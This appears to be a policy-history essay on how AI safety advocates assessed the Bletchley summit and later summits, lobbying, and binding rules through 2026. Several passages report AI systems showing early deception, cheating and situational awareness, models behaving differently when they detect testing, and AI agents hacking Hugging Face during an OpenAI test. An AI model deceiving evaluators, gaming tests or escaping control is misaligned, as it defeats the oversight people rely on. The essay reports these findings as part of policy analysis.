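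ControlAI later claimed to have "ensured" that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies. The declaration contains no such endorsement, but ControlAI hasn't shown that its campaign was responsible. It offers neither an earlier draft with an endorsement that negotiators then removed nor an official who said the campaign had changed the text. The published extracts from the British draft of 16 October already asked developers to be open about their plans, much as the final text does. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had to accept the wording, and some may have had their own reasons not to endorse a policy written by a few mostly American companies.

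The victory was also limited. ControlAI may have kept the name of scaling policies out of the declaration, but much of the idea is there. A company as open about its safety plans as the governments wanted would publish something much like a scaling policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh read the passage that way and called the companies' published policies a good step in the same direction.

ControlAI's other claims are no easier to confirm. It says that Sunak refused to use the term "responsible scaling" when someone expressly asked him to, but gives no date or transcript. It also lists his speech recognising AI as a "major extinction risk" among its achievements. But in that speech, on 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement from May, and ControlAI had existed for less than a month, so the center has the better claim to credit. ControlAI also says it made AI a front-page topic in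 Britain, but the prime minister was hosting a world summit on the subject, which could also explain the coverage.

### Progress made or safety required

The advocates and their sympathisers largely agreed about what had happened. None of them claimed that the declaration was binding, and Mowshowitz and ControlAI both noticed that it did not mention extinction. ControlAI wanted extinction in the text, but some experts outside the advocates' circle welcomed the omission. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that he was glad the focus had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks".

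Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds told the same outlet that the declaration focused too much on the distant risks of human-level AI and too little on urgent ones such as deepfakes in elections. That is nearly the opposite of Faisal's reading. Both readings are possible because the governments mentioned a wide range of risks without clearly ranking them.

The verdicts differed mostly because people judged the summit by different standards. In July, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, had set out what such a meeting could achieve. His list included shared statements by governments, the beginnings of new institutions, commitments from companies and a series of further summits. In the review that Mowshowitz quoted, Heim found that nearly all of this had been done and called it significant progress. A two-day meeting could produce every item on the list, so a summit could achieve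 them all without making the most powerful AI systems any less dangerous.

Martin used an even more forgiving standard. He wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit" and that the alternative was no meeting at all. This is a good defence of Sunak's decision to hold the event, but it doesn't show whether governments were doing enough.

On its page for the protest, PauseAI listed Britain's achievements with approval and then wrote that "good is not good enough". In one interview, Bengio credited governments with better understanding but insisted on licences that none of them had agreed to introduce.

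The advocates judged the summit by different standards because they disagreed about when dangerous AI would arrive. Someone who expects it in several decades can reasonably judge a first summit by whether it starts a process, but the speed of that process matters far more to someone who expects it within a few years. Heim noted that the compute used for training doubled roughly every six months, which was also the time until the next summit. At that rate, developers would be using four times as much by the summit in France. If human-level AI arrived by the end of 2026, as a forecast cited by PauseAI predicted, governments had about three years to get from a declaration to enforceable rules, and training compute would double about six times in that period, a 64-fold increase.

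Mowshowitz wrote that in five years people might look back on Bletchley as a watershed or decide that nothing important had happened there, and that neither outcome would surprise him.

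## How their judgment changed from 2024 to 2026

### Seoul

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and companies made its most important promises. Sixteen firms from the Middle East, Asia, Europe and the Americas agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

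ControlAI had spent the autumn of 2023 trying to stop governments from endorsing this approach. It may have helped keep scaling policies out of the Bletchley Declaration, but within seven months two governments announced something very similar for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, however, had expected written promises to give governments something to build on, and the Future of Life Institute soon tried to use the promises that way.

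The day before the Seoul summit, the institute was polite and slightly impatient. Bello (2024), in *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, credited governments with "meaningful steps forward" since Bletchley. The main example was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had already proposed in 2021. Bello asked for "compatible binding guardrails" and credible external evaluations of advanced models, but the key recommendation was more modest, that the new safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. In September 2023, Tegmark and Aguirre had wanted a blueprint for a global agency by May 2024. That May, their institute instead hoped that the Seoul and Paris summits would "pave the way" for one.

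Bengio's team published the interim version of its scientific report on 17 May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and included loss of control among the risks.

### The stocktaking before Paris

The Future of Life Institute gave its fullest later assessment of Bletchley in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, published on 6 February 2025, four days before the third summit opened in Paris. The institute identified one concrete legacy, the plan under which the British government tested frontier models before and after release. It also listed progress since Bletchley, including the Seoul commitments, the AI Act, a first meeting of the safety institutes in San Francisco and the full version of Bengio's report, which 30 countries backed.

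The institute later recalled that it had wanted Bletchley to produce a common understanding of the risks, an explicit statement that the problem was global, and a unified response. It left out the third aim of its 2023 paper, acceptance of urgent government intervention "including hard law where appropriate", on which governments had done the least. Tegmark and Aguirre signed both papers, so they presumably remembered this aim. They were writing to President Emmanuel Macron, and it would have been awkward to open with a list of what the first summit's host had refused.

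Their requests to France show that they had not given up on law. They wanted countries outside the EU to put the Seoul commitments on "a legislative footing", and they wanted leading companies to accept verification by independent third parties. They also asked governments to set red lines in five areas:

- autonomous replication or improvement;
- power seeking;
- assisting weapon development;
- cyberattacks;
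- deception.

This filled a gap in the Ditchley Park statement of 2023, whose signatories had demanded red lines without naming any. It would still have been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a red line, especially for power seeking and deception, where the evidence may depend on what the model is trying to do. The paper did not call for monitoring compute or licensing training runs, which the institute had wanted in 2023.

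The institute also suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for countries with critical AI capabilities to discuss general-purpose systems with the major companies, and one for wider public benefits. France had planned five tracks for Paris, and the institute may have worried that a broad programme would leave little time for frontier risk.

### Paris and the renamed institute

In Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Rachovitsa interpreted these decisions as a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities.

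The refusal is weak evidence for that reading, because a government could decline to sign a statement on inclusion and sustainability and still worry about frontier models. The renaming is better evidence, because "security" is narrower than "safety." Rachovitsa defines security as protection against external threats and malicious actors, whereas safety also covers harm that nobody intended. The British institute also removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of safety institutes, but the network rejected it, and the head of South Korea's institute said that safety risks "don't suddenly disappear."

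The British institute had not dropped loss of control by late 2026, although Rachovitsa wrote that it now focused only on security risks. This matters a great deal to the advocates, because the loss of control they fear is an unintended harm that needs no attacker. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. According to the transcript that the MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could go on to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute also warned that current safety methods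 have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Rachovitsa may still be right about bias and discrimination.

In a 2026 statement, PauseAI's British branch cited the renamed institute's finding that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Government testing had therefore given the advocates independent evidence, though the government still had no power to stop a model's release.

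### Bengio's report and the case for waiting

In November 2023 Bengio accepted that governments needed research capacity before they could regulate well, and he spent much of the next three years supplying the research. The first full edition of his report appeared in January 2025, followed by an interim update in October and a second edition in February 2026. The second edition ran to 220 pages and drew on 100 experts. Its writers had already concluded that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

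Yoshua Bengio told Transformer at the launch of the second edition that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He said researchers had now seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise the circumstances it is in). Capabilities were still advancing faster than methods for managing the risks, he said, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

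In 2023, Bengio had partly agreed with Sunak's case for delay, but by 2026 he thought governments had enough evidence to act on, even though much remained unknown. He said "I really don't know" when asked whether researchers could solve alignment before AI transformed the world.

According to the second edition, models can increasingly detect when they are being studied, which makes the pre-release testing planned at Bletchley harder. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently with customers, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. This gave the advocates reason to distrust good results, in addition to their long-standing objection that companies could ignore bad ones.

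Bengio took the argument about evidence further at the United Nations, where he co-chairs a separate scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel argued that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Like Bengio's other report, it made no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Leaving them out probably helped to keep many governments involved, but it also let each government accept the findings without acting on them.

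Outside that role Bengio became less restrained. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) reports that late in 2026 Bengio wrote an open letter asking employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Scott presents the letter as part of an effort to slow the release of unsafe models until regulation and safer designs catch up. In 2023 Bengio had addressed such appeals to governments. By late 2026 he was no longer relying on governments alone, though the letter does not show that he had given up on them.

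### New Delhi

Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the fourth summit, in India in February 2026, but that coordination "can be informal" and such events really help. Sympathetic observers had made a similar case for Bletchley. Bengio also thought an international agreement was in each country's rational interest, because every country wants the others to follow rules, and he compared such an agreement to the management of nuclear risks.

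Russell spoke in New Delhi on 20 February, at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He distinguished the technical problem of building safe systems from the political problem of preventing anyone from building unsafe ones. He argued that the political problem needs coordinated international action because the harm crosses borders. His position had barely changed since the Ditchley Park statement.

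Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, was more alarmed. He said the greatest danger was the "cut-throat race" towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he called for a slowdown. He also thought investors could no longer restrain the leading companies, because the companies could easily replace any money a cautious investor withheld. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, preferred to start with shared reporting of incidents and did not believe there was a single fix.

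Britain put loss of control on the official programme at Bletchley. In New Delhi, Russell and Tallinn spoke at a session that Russell's association co-hosted and the Future of Life Institute helped sponsor.

### From safety rules to a ban

By then the institute had made a more drastic demand. Its statement of 22 October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories named in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025) include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tegmark was pleased that worry about superintelligence was "getting out of the nerd bubble".

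The 2025 statement calls for a potentially much longer ban than the pause letter of March 2023, but on fewer systems. The letter asked for a six-month pause on all training above the level of GPT-4. The statement's prohibition would last until its condition was met, perhaps for ever, but it covers only systems vastly more capable than humans. Tegmark insisted that this was compatible with pushing AI forward. The burden of proof is the same as at Ditchley Park, but it would be much harder to meet, because in 2023 a developer would only have had to satisfy a regulator, whereas now it would have to wait for broad agreement among scientists.

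A ban of this kind would be hard to apply because nobody can tell in advance exactly which training run would produce superintelligence. A government would need an earlier trigger, such as a set amount of compute or a dangerous capability, and the declaration left out measures of that kind.

ControlAI turned from advertising to lobbying. In December 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians it had no previous contact with, offering to brief them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them MPs and peers at Westminster and the rest members of the devolved legislatures. The statement mentions extinction, which ControlAI had complained in 2023 was missing from the declaration. The signatories also describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

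These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who acknowledge a conflict of interest because their group works with ControlAI. They rate the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. It was persuading backbenchers, but the assessment's data show that it had little contact with the ministers who make government policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

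In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills like this rarely become law without government support, so it mainly serves to put pressure on ministers.

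Miotti (2026) made the same demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". ControlAI's newer slogan is easier to explain to an MP than Miotti's 2023 plan for compute limits, but it is less specific.

PauseAI made the clearest late appeal to Bletchley. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said that a pause would let other nations exploit AI to Britain's disadvantage. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, replied in the group's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. He wanted an international agreement to pause frontier systems until there was clear consensus that people could build and govern them safely, and he expected the country that had hosted Bletchley to "lead it, not duck it".

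Miller answers the objection as Kendall put it, but not the harder question of how to get the United States and China to agree. In 2023, their signatures on the Bletchley Declaration were the best evidence that such an agreement was possible. By September 2026, Trump was rejecting any international scheme to govern AI, and China was building its own organisation, which 29 countries had signed up to in July.

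The Future of Life Institute also came to want more than declarations. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, which stated the danger more plainly than anything in the Bletchley text. The institute had praised such statements in the past. This time its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the new appeals but wrote in *Statement* that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions."

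Aguirre wanted every country to introduce licences that would require companies to guarantee safety before development and again before release. He now put licensing first, although the institute had kept it out of its 2023 draft declaration. He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a halt to recursive self-improvement, and he wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. He argued that companies had "already lost control of their products", a few months after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. One escape during a test does not prove that companies have permanently lost control, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction.

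### Binding rules at the end of 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

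The EU's rules cover several items that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023, including better cybersecurity and a rule triggered by compute. But companies do not need a licence and may train models of any size. The EU's threshold is also ten times the worldwide ceiling that Miotti and Wasil proposed. The EU asks companies above its threshold to test and report, whereas ControlAI would have had most of them stop.

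The Future of Life Institute attributes the Act's rules on general-purpose models largely to lobbying by itself and its allies, not to Bletchley. The summits are connected to the Act more indirectly, through the code of practice that helps companies comply with it. In 2025 the institute wanted the EU to write the Seoul commitments into this code, which the Commission had appointed Bengio to help draft. Some of what companies promised at the summits could therefore gain legal weight in Europe.

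The United States lost its main compute rule when Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His June 2026 order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate in that time. The renamed American institute has testing agreements with five leading companies, so the Bletchley idea of government testing has survived there too, also on a voluntary basis.

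Some US states have acted on their own. New York has adopted an AI safety law, and Illinois has passed a bill that the Future of Life Institute called the strongest in America.

Britain still has no binding law for frontier models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November Burnham announced that he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

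Burnham took up the 70 parliamentarians' suggestion of a forum, but not their proposed ban. He put human control first, whereas the Bletchley governments had mentioned it only indirectly. His office did not say whether the compact would be binding. In the meantime, he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation.

Companies made another set of promises in early December. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten principles for responsible development, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The talks began after King Charles invited the participants to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation drafted the text. Three years earlier, at the foundation's home, Ditchley Park, Bengio, Russell and their Chinese colleagues had asked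 for the power to shut down dangerous systems.
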